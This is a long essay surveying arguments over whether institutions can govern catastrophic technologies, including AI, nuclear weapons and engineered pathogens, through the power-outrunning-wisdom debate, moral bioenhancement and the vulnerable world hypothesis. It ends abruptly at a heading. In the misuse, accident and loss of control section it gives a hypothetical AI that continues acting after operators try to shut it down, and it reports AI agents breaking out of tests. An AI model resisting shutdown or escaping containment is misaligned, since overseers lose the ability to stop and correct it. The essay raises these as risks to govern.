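# Whether human institutions are mature enough to manage catastrophic technologies such as advanced AI

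## What it means to call institutions mature enough

Nuclear weapons give whoever controls them the power to kill millions of people. Engineered pathogens could do the same, and many scientists and officials now say that advanced artificial intelligence could too. Once such a technology exists, someone must decide who may use it, check that users obey, and act when they do not. People have long disagreed about whether today's governments, companies and international bodies can do this work. Some writers hold that human power has grown faster than human wisdom. Others think that only much stronger global control would be enough, that institutions learn what they need as a technology spreads, or that the outcome depends on incentives and very little on wisdom.

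In AI, one company may do most of the deciding and checking itself. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets danger levels for its own models in a document called the Preparedness Framework. The highest level is "critical". In August 2026 the company announced that it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities in one of its models. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether a model had reached a dangerous level. This is a second-hand account from a campaign group, and OpenAI may have given the team's work to other staff. It is unclear who outside OpenAI could have said whether the work was continuing. ITWeb's opinion piece *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* raises the general questions of who approves deployment, who checks the outputs, and who is accountable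 when something goes wrong.

In this dispute, institutional maturity means that a society's institutions can foresee a danger, agree on limits, enforce them and correct mistakes before the harm is irreversible.

### Five abilities

The definition names four abilities: foresight, coordination on limits, enforcement and correction. It also implicitly requires a fifth, restraint, because agreed limits have little effect if the parties cannot hold back. A society can have some of these abilities and lack others.

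- Foresight means seeing a danger early. The geochemist Clair Patterson built up a network of people worried about lead in the environment, a case that Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, give as an example of early warning. Patterson published his warning in 1965. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles outright only in 1996, so foresight ran decades ahead of restraint.
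- Restraint means leaving alone something that one could have. Sweden worked towards an atomic bomb in the 1950s and gave it up in the 1960s. That was one country's choice, and the United States and the Soviet Union had no agreed limit on their own missiles until 1972.
- Coordination means settling on common limits. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, governments including those of Germany, Italy and Japan renounced war as an instrument of policy. They created no means of holding one another to it, and by 1939 all three had attacked other countries.
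- Enforcement means making people keep to the limits. The Soviet state was good at getting its orders obeyed. It was much worse at hearing bad news: tests in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power of one type of reactor, and engineers refitted those reactors only after the flaw had contributed to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.
- Correction means finding a mistake and putting it right. American regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a danger they had failed to foresee.

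Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, uses that same accident as a comparison for AI. According to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, he thinks it may take a serious incident, such as an AI-enabled attack on power generation or the financial system, before governments regulate AI properly. He may be right about governments, but they can learn this way only if the first accident is small enough to recover from, which is why the definition ends with the words about irreversible harm.

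### Capacity, will and time

Someone who calls an institution immature may mean that it cannot do the job, is unwilling to do it, or will finish too late.

An institution's capacity depends on its staff, money, knowledge and legal powers, and also on how its people work together. Yang and Sandberg summarise experiments in which small groups did a wide range of tasks, including brainstorming, negotiation, mathematics and moral reasoning. Some groups did better than others on nearly everything, and a single factor explained 43% of the variance in performance. Members' individual skill mattered less than how they dealt with one another, for instance whether they picked up social cues and took roughly equal turns to speak. If this carries over to governments, hiring cleverer officials will do less good than changing how ministries share what they know. That is a big assumption, because the members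 of a laboratory group share a single task and have no military power.

Will is harder to observe. When an agency never inspects a factory, it can be hard to tell from outside whether it has no inspectors or has been told not to inspect. Hinton told the Guardian he believes the heads of the large AI companies understand the risks but would rather have the money. This is a complaint about will, and neither he nor his critics can easily settle it because it concerns other people's motives.

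Mature institutions also have to act in time. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) describes the "pacing problem", the tendency of governance to fall behind technology. One cause is that developers know more about a new technology than the officials who oversee them. Another is that waiting and acting early both carry risks. Officials who wait for clear evidence may find that change has become slow, or that the catastrophe has already happened, while those who act early have to guess at effects that are very hard to predict. The survey expects AI to speed up science, which would make the pacing problem worse.

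An institution can therefore improve every year and still fall further behind the technology it manages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point in reply to people who trust institutions to adapt. Suppose a technology's power and society's ability to control it both start at 1, power doubles every year, and control grows by half every year. After three years, power is at 8 and control is at about 3.4. Control has more than tripled, but the gap has grown from zero to 4.6. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a scale for measuring real ones. The paper acknowledges that its framework can yield a gap only if the scales are fixed and comparable, and that it offers no calibrated measure of how effective institutions are. The argument shows that real adaptation can still fail, but finding out how often it does would take evidence.

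Fixing the year 2000 bug, which threatened to make computers misread dates, was at the easy end of the range. The repairs took a great deal of testing and coordination, according to ITWeb, but the fault had identifiable causes and practical remedies. Everybody also knew the exact deadline, and the computers' owners were mostly willing to act because they wanted their machines to keep working.

Each shortage needs a different remedy. A bigger budget can pay for inspectors, but it does little about a government that wants the forbidden weapon for itself. When time is short, the options are to prepare earlier or to slow the technology down.

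### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The abilities institutions need also depend on how the harm would come about. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology by a person, group or state to cause mass death or lasting damage to civilization. An accident is harm that nobody intends, caused by failures of people or equipment. Loss of control over an AI system means the system acts in ways its operators did not intend and can no longer stop or correct.

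Take an AI system that helps biologists design viruses for medical use. If a terrorist uses it to design a weapon, that is misuse. If a biologist trusts the system's wrong prediction that a virus is harmless, and the virus escapes, that is an accident. If the system keeps ordering materials and running experiments after its operators have tried to shut it down, they have lost control of it.

Misuse is the AI danger that most resembles older ones. The survey of long-term impacts warns that AI could help people with little specialist training to make dangerous pathogens from easily obtained materials. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the term "hazardous deliverables" for dangerous technologies that people develop with an AI system's help. It points out that people built nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without such help. It leaves hazardous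 deliverables outside its technical programme, though it says that related principles of safe and ethical oversight could deal with them. That division of labour seems fair. Making an AI system perfectly obedient would not prevent misuse, because the system would also obey terrorists.

Misuse, accidents and loss of control require different work from institutions. People who misuse a technology look for ways around the rules, so institutions need to control access, gather intelligence and deter them. Engineering standards and honest reporting do more against accidents. Loss of control requires technical means of stopping a system, because punishing people afterwards is of little use if nobody can stop it. An event can fall into more than one category. When an AI agent breaks out of a badly secured test, as several did in 2026, its developers have had an accident and have also lost control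 of the agent, at least briefly.

### Why sensible actors can fail together

Even if every institution has the capacity, will and time to look after its own interests well, the outcome can still be bad for all of them. This is a collective action problem, in which all the actors end up worse off when each makes the best choice for itself. At a concert, for example, the people in front stand up to see better and the people behind them then have to stand too, until everyone is less comfortable and has the same view as before.

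Arguments about dangerous technology often use two simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose the owners of two shops on the same street would both like to close on Sundays. Each can gain customers by opening if the other closes, and will lose customers by closing if the other opens. If both open, they split the same trade as if both had closed, but neither owner gets a day off.

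In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate. Suppose two neighbours want to carry a piano upstairs. Each is glad to lift if the other does, but would be foolish to lift alone. If the piano stays in the hall, it is probably because one of them doubted that the other would lift.

The neighbours need only a believable promise, but each shopkeeper gains by breaking the promise, so the shopkeepers also need something that changes their incentives, such as a law on Sunday closing. Governments in an arms race may be in either position, and they may disagree about which. Verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, can be enough by itself in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma it helps only if a party caught cheating suffers for it, even if only by losing the other side's cooperation.

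Yang and Sandberg think that people who study catastrophic risk rely too much on such games. The models usually have few players and fixed rules, whereas real dangers involve many actors whose interactions change over time. The models also focus attention on failures of coordination rather than on what groups can do better than any of their members. Yang and Sandberg would rather ask how a group can pool its members' scattered information and use it to reach common goals. This approach works well for assurance games, where the players lack information. It helps less with the shopkeepers, who already understand their situation but have no reason to act differently.

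### Whose maturity?

Calling institutions "mature" compares them to a person growing up. The astronomer Carl Sagan made a similar comparison when he spoke of humanity's "technological adolescence". More recently, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a post about superintelligence that much depends on "how humanity acts over the next year", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Both phrases describe humanity as if it were one person, but it is not obvious that humanity has the single body, single memory and more or less single will that an adolescent has.

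The philosophers List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that certain organised groups are agents in their own right, distinct from the people who compose them. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out three conditions for being an agent of any sort. The entity must have states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs.

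The argument for counting some groups as agents is that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. If an explanation requires a property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real. Courts also qualify, but the pedestrians on a street at one moment do not, because ascribing a common purpose to them would not improve any explanation. List also excludes striking workers and villagers who join in providing a public good, because although they cooperate, the beliefs, goals and actions are still those of the individuals.

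Humanity meets these conditions poorly. The United Nations General Assembly can pass resolutions that state what most governments want, but it has no force to carry them out. An account of the Cold War has to ascribe aims to the United States and the Soviet Union, but ascribing a further aim to humanity would add nothing. List allows for deep conflict among the members of a group agent, and every large state has plenty of it, so disagreement alone doesn't rule humanity out. At best, humanity resembles the villagers, because it lacks the organisation to reach a decision despite disagreement and then act on it.

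"Is humanity mature enough?" therefore has to be a question about the states, companies and other bodies that can act, and about the arrangements between them. The experiments on small groups suggest that the average wisdom of eight billion people is a poor measure of their maturity. The metaphor also misleads because institutions, unlike children who are fed and looked after, do not mature by getting older. They can also lose an ability they once had, for example when a government closes its inspectorate or withdraws from a treaty.

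A weightier objection is that powerful states have used the charge of immaturity to justify ruling other people. After the First World War, Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations described the inhabitants of territories lost by Germany and the Ottoman Empire as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" and placed them under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations". It graded them by "stage of the development". Some communities formerly under Turkish rule could have provisional recognition as nations, with a foreign power to advise and assist them. The peoples of Central Africa were to live under foreign administration, and a foreign power could govern South West Africa and certain Pacific islands as part of its own territory.

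Article 22 contains no test by which a people could show that it was ready to govern itself. The governing power wrote the annual report on its own conduct, and the commission that examined the reports could only advise. The "advanced nations" had also just come out of a war that killed millions of people. Four decades later, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960) rejected this reasoning, stating that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It passed by 89 votes to none, with 9 abstentions, according to the United Nations yearbook for 1960.

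The same language survived in arguments about nuclear weapons. Krige, in *Constructing world order*, finds that policymakers in the United States and Western Europe contrasted a rational and responsible "us" with an emotional and unpredictable "them" when they justified denying the weapons to others. He argues that these policymakers provoked the proliferation they wanted to curb by demeaning would-be nuclear powers as "uncivilised". Insult can hardly be the whole explanation, since India, for one, had a nuclear-armed China on its border. But the habit does spread to the countries it demeans. An analysis in the Peace Science Digest describes how Americans treat India as a potentially irresponsible country that needs watching, while India portrays Pakistan as politically not fully evolved.

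The objection counts against ranking peoples by maturity, and against letting those who call themselves mature do the ranking. We can still ask who, for a given technology, would notice a danger, hold back, agree on limits, enforce them and correct mistakes, and whether they have the capacity, will and time to do so. These questions apply to the United States as much as to Pakistan, and the answers are not obviously reassuring for the old nuclear powers. An American president, for example, can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Dropping the word "maturity" does not remove the inequality that the objection is about, because any working system of control gives somebody the power to inspect and punish. The states and companies that already have the technology are the most likely to hold that power.

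## The case that power has outrun wisdom

Many writers who doubt that humanity can manage dangerous technology argue that people have become far better at changing the world, and at destroying parts of it, but only a little better at deciding what to do with that power. In a well-known modern version of this argument, the philosopher Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice*, a book about threats to the whole human future, that humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. The argument is about a century old, and its proponents disagree about what humanity lacks.

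### A century of the same complaint

Bertrand Russell's *Icarus* (1924) made this case in reply to a cheerful forecast of scientific progress by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Russell argued that in a stable environment, a species reaches a balance between its appetites and its circumstances. Wolves need a fierce hunger because food is hard to get, but their descendants, domestic dogs, overeat when allowed. He thought science had upset the same balance in people, who could now use factories, railways and newspapers to act on their instincts for power and rivalry. The danger was "over-fighting". Industry had organised whole nations but not the world, partly because rich men enjoyed winning more than they enjoyed money. He compared them to football teams, which would rather compete than score many more goals by taking turns at an open net.

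Russell's complaint was about motives. He thought that intelligence would be enough to make the world almost a paradise if people acted rationally on what they wanted, but that hatred distorts their view of their own interests, so more knowledge would make matters worse. The objection to ranking peoples by maturity applies fully to him, since he hoped a world government might make "subject races" less prolific.

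In a 1946 telegram asking Americans for money to educate the public about atomic energy, Albert Einstein wrote that the power of the atom had changed "everything save our modes of thinking". Carl Sagan's phrase "technological adolescence" added the idea of a stage that ends. He connected it with the search for signals from other planets, because a signal would prove that another civilization had survived it. The comparison is more hopeful than the evidence allows. We know that most adolescents survive because we have seen billions of them, but we have seen only one technological civilization, and we don't yet know whether it will survive.

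In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humans facing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, to small children playing with a bomb. His reason, quoted in the forum post *Urgent*, was the mismatch "between the power of our plaything and the immaturity of our conduct". In the book there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult to call. One sensible child can't protect the others, because the children have no way of stopping one another. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has voiced a similar doubt about humanity's maturity.

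Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, describes humanity's character as if it were a person's and asks for more prudence, patience and wisdom, which he calls "civilizational virtues." A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If that were an eighty-year life, humanity, at 200,000 years, would be sixteen. On this scale a four-year election cycle lasts a few hours, so a government that plans three elections ahead is planning less than a day ahead.

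Ord accepts that humanity "is not a coherent agent" (World Economic Forum, 2020). Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, examines whether a civilization can have virtues. On a strict account, which he takes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, a group has a virtue only if its members commit themselves, as members, to a good end because it is good, and reliably achieve it. Humanity is nowhere near this. On a looser account, a group has a virtue to the extent that it tends to act rightly when the occasion arises. Sandberg concludes that civilizations can be virtuous in principle, but allows that today's world may be too poorly coordinated to count as a single civilization. Ord can rely on a weaker claim, because he also offers the virtues simply as a way of finding weaknesses. In that sense, calling humanity impatient means that parliaments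 seldom pay for protection that will be useful only after their members have left office.

### The argument by premises

Behind these images is an argument with four premises:

1. People's power to destroy grows quickly.
2. Institutions improve slowly.
3. Institutions improve mainly by learning from mistakes.
4. Some mistakes allow no second try.

If all four are true and nothing else changes, people will probably make an unrecoverable mistake before their institutions have learned to prevent it.

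The growth of destructive power is easy to show for weapons. Ord notes that the Hiroshima bomb did the damage of thousands of ordinary bombs, and that within a few years one thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War. The growth hasn't been steady, though. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, still more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

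The claim that institutions improve slowly is harder to support, and Ord supplies much of the evidence against it. Before the Industrial Revolution one person in ten could read and write, and now more than eight in ten can. Reformers have won rights for women, children and minorities, and violence is much less accepted than it was. He also quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who asked in 1830 why people who saw only improvement behind them should expect deterioration ahead. So the premise has to be that institutions improve more slowly than power grows, which can be true even if they improve a good deal. In the invented example, control more than tripled and the gap still kept growing.

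In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2016) describes a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. Power grows faster and faster because people use each breakthrough to make the next, while wisdom has mostly come from mistakes. People invented fire and later fire alarms and extinguishers, then the car and later driving schools, seat belts and airbags. Wisdom could lag for a while because it caught up when people needed it. Tegmark argues that with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI, people have to get things right the first time because they may not get a second chance.

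The case depends on that last step. Without it, dangerous AI would be like the car, which societies learned to manage even though it has killed millions of people. If that step is right, how fast institutions learn hardly matters, because they have nothing to learn from until the mistake has happened.

Yet few disasters fit the description. Ord limits his subject to events that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, and he calls it a "large and needless exaggeration" to count every nuclear war among them. A war or an engineered plague that killed a hundred million people would be an atrocity with few precedents, but the survivors would still have governments and a second try, and they would probably change the rules. The argument is strongest for extinction and weaker for the far more numerous disasters that fall short of it.

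Institutions can also learn without suffering a disaster first. Engineers fixed the Y2K bug in most of the world's computers before 2000, and astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids that come near the Earth. Institutions learn from near misses too, although less than one would hope. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. In Ord's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no radio contact, thought that war might already have started, and ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. On the group's other three submarines, the two officers' agreement would have been enough, but B-59 also happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, and he refused. The story rests largely on what people aboard recalled many years later.

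Washington and Moscow learned from the crisis, and set up a direct line between their leaders the next year. But the Americans drew their lessons without knowing about the torpedo, or about more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons that Soviet forces had brought to Cuba to use against an invasion fleet. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Ord thinks this was too pessimistic given what Kennedy knew, but that the facts he didn't know make it about right. Ord's own estimate is 10 to 50 per cent. When governments keep a near miss secret for decades, nobody else can learn from it in the meantime.

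The meaning of "wisdom" is also unclear. Tegmark traces humanity's failures to bad Nash equilibria, in which collective action problems leave people stuck. His remedy includes laws and economic systems that reward people for acting in the common interest, so "wisdom" now covers insight, kindness, good law and well-designed markets. If it means whatever would have prevented a catastrophe, we cannot say that humanity lacks it until the catastrophe has happened. The claim should rest on something people could observe beforehand.

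### Maturity as a falling risk

One possible measure of institutional maturity is how quickly the danger declines. If the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe stays at 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%. The chance of surviving two centuries is about 13%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero over longer periods.

Suppose instead that the risk starts at the same 1% but falls by 5% of its value each year, to 0.95% in the second year, 0.90% in the third, and less than 0.1% by the fiftieth. The chance of surviving the century is then about 82%. In both cases people begin with equally dangerous technology and equally poor protection, but they improve at different rates.

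| Yearly change in a risk that starts at 1% | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|
| Rises by 1% | 18% |
| Stays the same | 37% |
| Falls by 1% | 53% |
| Falls by 5% | 82% |
| Falls by 10% | 90% |

If the risk keeps falling by 5% a year, the chance of surviving forever is also about 82%. The yearly risks add up to the starting risk divided by the rate of decline, which is 1% divided by 5%, or 20%. The chance of catastrophe is slightly lower, about 18%, because humanity can be destroyed only once. About half of this danger comes in the first fourteen years. If the decline begins ten years later, the chance of surviving the century drops from 82% to 74%.

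On this definition, a mature society can tolerate danger as long as it reduces that danger quickly. Ord similarly asks humanity to bring the risk down to a sustainable level and keep it there. His guesses are lower than the figures in the example. He puts the risk of extinction or permanent collapse at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for this one, or roughly 0.2% a year. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a slightly less than even chance of lasting four centuries.

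Nobody can determine such rates from the historical record. For natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, the record is long enough to set a limit on the risk. If they had carried even a 1% risk per century, humanity would have had about two chances in a billion of surviving its first 2,000 centuries, so the true risk must be smaller. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years. At a risk of 1% a year, a world like ours would still have had a 45% chance of surviving this long, so its survival is weak evidence that the risk is lower. Ord describes his figures as best guesses that are open to revision.

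The smooth curve is the least realistic part of the example. A new technology can push the risk back up in a single year. Bostrom compares this to drawing an unlucky ball from an urn of inventions. A society that had halved its nuclear risk could lose the whole gain if someone found a cheap way to make pathogens.

### Unfit for the future

If maturity is a rate of improvement, it matters what slows that improvement. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu blame human nature. Their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) completes an argument they began in 2008 and defended in a reply to their main critic. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu 2011) starts from the fact that for nearly all of their history humans lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone else, and had tools that affected only their immediate surroundings and the near future. Persson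 and Savulescu argue that moral psychology, the feelings and habits of thought people use to tell right from wrong, is still suited to that way of life.

Hauskeller (2012), reviewing the book, lists several moral shortcomings. People feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow, and they care mostly about those near to them in space and time. They also respond weakly to large numbers, so the starvation of millions can disturb them less than the starvation of one person. A sense of fairness makes up for much of this among people who know one another. Sotala (2012), in *Book review*, describes a concern raised in the book that climate change and weapons of mass destruction require sacrifices for strangers, which individuals and states are very unlikely to make.

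The second step is that harming is easier than benefiting. Most adults who can drive could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but most will never have a chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu explain this by comparing a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards in place to stand and falls if one is removed. The most extreme case is what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. No benefit matches it, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

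Technology makes this worse by giving more people the means of mass killing. In the mid-twentieth century a few states could destroy the world, and Persson and Savulescu think that perhaps millions of people will be able to this century. Even a tiny proportion of malevolent people would then be too many. If one person in a hundred million wanted to commit mass murder, there would be about eighty such people worldwide.

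We cannot expect voters to correct the problem, because they have the same psychology. According to Hauskeller, the book argues that a liberal democracy can adopt only popular policies, and that restrictions to protect future generations and distant strangers will not be popular. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes Persson and Savulescu's fear that democracy will end history by failing. They conclude that people need moral enhancement, meaning better motives, above all more altruism and a stronger sense of justice. They say schools and parents should keep trying to improve these motives, but scientists should also look for drugs or genetic changes that would do so, an approach they call moral bioenhancement. They cite twin studies as evidence that both traits have a biological basis, which makes a treatment conceivable but does not show that anyone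 can produce one.

### Freedom to fall

John Harris, a philosopher who favours most other kinds of human enhancement, is their most persistent opponent. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) draws on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that freedom lies between knowing what is good and doing it, and that a person who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right.

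Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement would leave people free on either view of what freedom requires. If people can be free even though causes fully determine what they do, enhancement takes nothing away. It only makes those causes more often lead people to do what they believe is good. If freedom requires that causes leave something open, no treatment can be fully effective, and the freedom remains. Nobody thinks a kind person who finds it impossible to torture a child is less free than a person who is tempted to.

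This seems right about someone who chooses the treatment, but it is less convincing about the scheme as a whole, because in 2008 they said a safe and effective enhancement should be compulsory. A state that alters its citizens' motives also weakens their power to object to it. The state already makes children go to school, partly to shape their character, but pupils can grow up to reject what their teachers told them.

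The two sides later argued about an imaginary computer called the God Machine, which would predict people's decisions and block the atrocious ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defended the restrictions because they protect victims. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asked whether anything that denies people the chance to choose to be good can count as moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu conceded in *Enharrisment* (2016) that the machine would undermine freedom and would not be moral enhancement as they understand it. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, points out that Harris still needs to explain why the freedom to do wrong should outweigh the value of people doing right. That will be hard to explain when the wrong is the murder of millions. Harris says he hopes he would have the courage to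 put freedom ahead of survival, but he would also be making that choice for everyone else.

Harris also disputes the claim about harm. Persson and Savulescu had pointed to a gunman who killed 32 people within minutes and said that people can almost never save so many lives so fast. Harris answers that in December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb on an airliner carrying 290 people. Vaccination has also saved millions of lives. Persson and Savulescu reply that rescuers must wait for a threat they happen to be able to stop, while killers can act whenever they like. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme that had to reach every country.

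Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument in this exchange about individuals. But they also acknowledge that laws and security measures prevent or discourage pilots, doctors and chefs from misusing their daily opportunities to kill hundreds of people. One person acting alone can do more harm than good, but an organisation can make such harm rare without changing anyone's character, which is a reason to look first at institutions.

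### Wider cooperation without new biology

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell develop that thought in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They accept that evolution gave people a tendency to favour their own group, but they think it depends on conditions. People grow suspicious of outsiders when they face disease, scarcity and hostile neighbours, but they can extend moral concern a long way when they are safe, reasonably well off, and have institutions that reward dealing with strangers. Campaigners abolished legal slavery in most of the world within about a century and a half, and women won the vote in most countries in less, which is too little time for human genes to have changed much.

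Persson and Savulescu themselves cite a figure that supports the same conclusion. The psychologist Steven Pinker calculated that if the wars of the twentieth century had killed the same share of people as wars in a typical tribal society, two billion would have died. The actual number was about 100 million. The tribal data come from a limited number of groups, and scholars dispute how typical they are. The true ratio may be much smaller than twenty to one, but people in both kinds of society had the same moral biology.

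They answer that weapons have improved more than behaviour. Wars may be rarer, but a single war could now end life on Earth. They also suspect that tolerance is often a façade, and cite Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s as places where hatred broke through. Buchanan and Powell can accept both examples, since they argue that concern for outsiders shrinks when people feel threatened. But this seriously limits their optimism, because the institutions that widen cooperation may weaken in the sort of emergency in which a dangerous technology is most tempting.

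Harris would rely on education and better reasoning. He argues that racism, for example, rests largely on false beliefs, which reasoning can correct. Persson and Savulescu partly agree, but reply that many people already know what is right and fail to do it, and that more knowledge won't help them. Harris also objects that malice is only part of the danger, because foolish and careless people can cause disasters too, and kindness does not make anyone competent. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and say that moral improvement is necessary but not sufficient.

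### The problem of time

The most serious problem with Persson and Savulescu's case for moral bioenhancement is time. They admit that the techniques are not imminent and that finding them may take "quite possibly too much time". Harris adds that after scientists had discovered a treatment, they would have to perfect it, nearly everybody would have to receive it, and a still longer period would have to pass before anyone knew whether it worked. If the treatment were genetic, the first treated children would also have to grow up and take over from today's presidents and generals.

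By the earlier arithmetic, if the risk stays at 1% a year for fifty years before falling by 5% a year, the chance of surviving the century is about 50%, compared with 82% if the fall begins at once. Someone certain that moral bioenhancement would work in fifty years would still have to reduce the danger by other means until then.

It is also unclear who would start. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work for the Very Reason It Is Claimed to Be Desirable*, argues that the proposal defeats itself, because voters too short-sighted to accept a higher fuel tax for their grandchildren's sake would have to agree to change their own characters for the same purpose. Russell saw this problem in 1924, when he imagined a secret society of physiologists kidnapping all the world's rulers on one day and injecting them with benevolence. He added that the physiologists would first have to take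 the drug themselves, because otherwise they would rather win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits.

Persson and Savulescu reply in effect that urgency is a reason to try everything, so scientists should look for biological means even though education or clearer thinking might turn out to be enough. This is a reasonable case for funding some research but a poor basis for a plan, since the dangers they describe already exist. Their account of the problem is more useful than their proposed solution. If voters do neglect distant people and large numbers, designers of institutions can allow for it, for example by giving an independent agency a long-term budget that politicians cannot easily raid before an election.

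### Slowing technology or strengthening institutions

Most people who think that power has outrun wisdom would rather speed up wisdom than slow down power. Ord says that he is not arguing against technology, without which humanity would eventually fall to an asteroid or some other natural disaster. Tegmark wants wisdom to progress faster. Persson and Savulescu are more critical, suggesting that technological progress has been a change for the worse, all things considered, since about when it gave people the means to cause Ultimate Harm, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. Even so, they would not halt science, because they need it to find the treatments they propose.

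Harris argues that every year's delay in medical research leads to the deaths of people whom an earlier discovery would have saved. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before doctors eradicated it. This is a strong argument against slowing science in general, but a much weaker one against delaying one dangerous line of work, such as making pathogens more contagious, if other research can continue.

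In the falling-risk example, slowing a dangerous technology keeps the yearly risk low, and better institutions make it fall faster. The total danger is roughly the starting risk divided by the rate of decline, so halving the starting risk does about as much good as doubling the rate of decline. But a society that only slows down never reaches safety. At a constant risk of 0.5% a year, it has a 61% chance of surviving one century and a 37% chance of surviving two. A society that only builds institutions may find that new inventions raise the risk faster than it can reduce it. The argument is best read as a case for slowing the few technologies whose mistakes might be final and using the time to build institutions to inspect and restrain them, since a pause alone only postpones the danger.

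Strengthening institutions and slowing the technology both require governments to hold back together, and the argument's premise is that they are bad at this. Stronger institutions can at least start small, with one country's inspectorate or a treaty between two rivals. A slowdown is harder because a single country that refuses can keep advancing the technology. Russell and Einstein both concluded that the world needed a common government. Russell expected it to come only by force, perhaps through American domination, and to be cruel and despotic at first. He still thought it necessary, but at the end of his essay he wondered whether the collapse of civilization might be preferable.

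## The vulnerable world argument and the price of global control

Russell wanted a world government because he distrusted human motives. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), arrives at nearly the same remedy by considering what people might one day invent. He compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far are white (beneficial), and some are grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. If the urn does hold a black ball, people who keep drawing will eventually pull it out, and they cannot un-invent the technology.

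### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. Physicists later found that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

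Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread it. Even if he won over President Roosevelt and the government closed every university physics department, some dismissed students would guess why, and physicists abroad would make the same discovery independently. The government could then restrict the materials, but even if it banned glass, broken panes would remain available for a long time. In the optimistic version of the story, people destroy many cities, the survivors give up glass and electricity, and police raid homes and execute anyone who has the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb.

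*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) bears on whether it was luck that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make. It points out that the energy in them is cheap. At wholesale prices, electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000. The first bombs were expensive for other reasons, such as the cost of producing the nuclear material, and nobody could have known that before doing the physics.

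He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains thinly coated in oxide. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so a chemist who learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry. If it holds, the inhabitants could have a spotless safety record for thousands of years and still have no evidence about the danger.

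### The hypothesis

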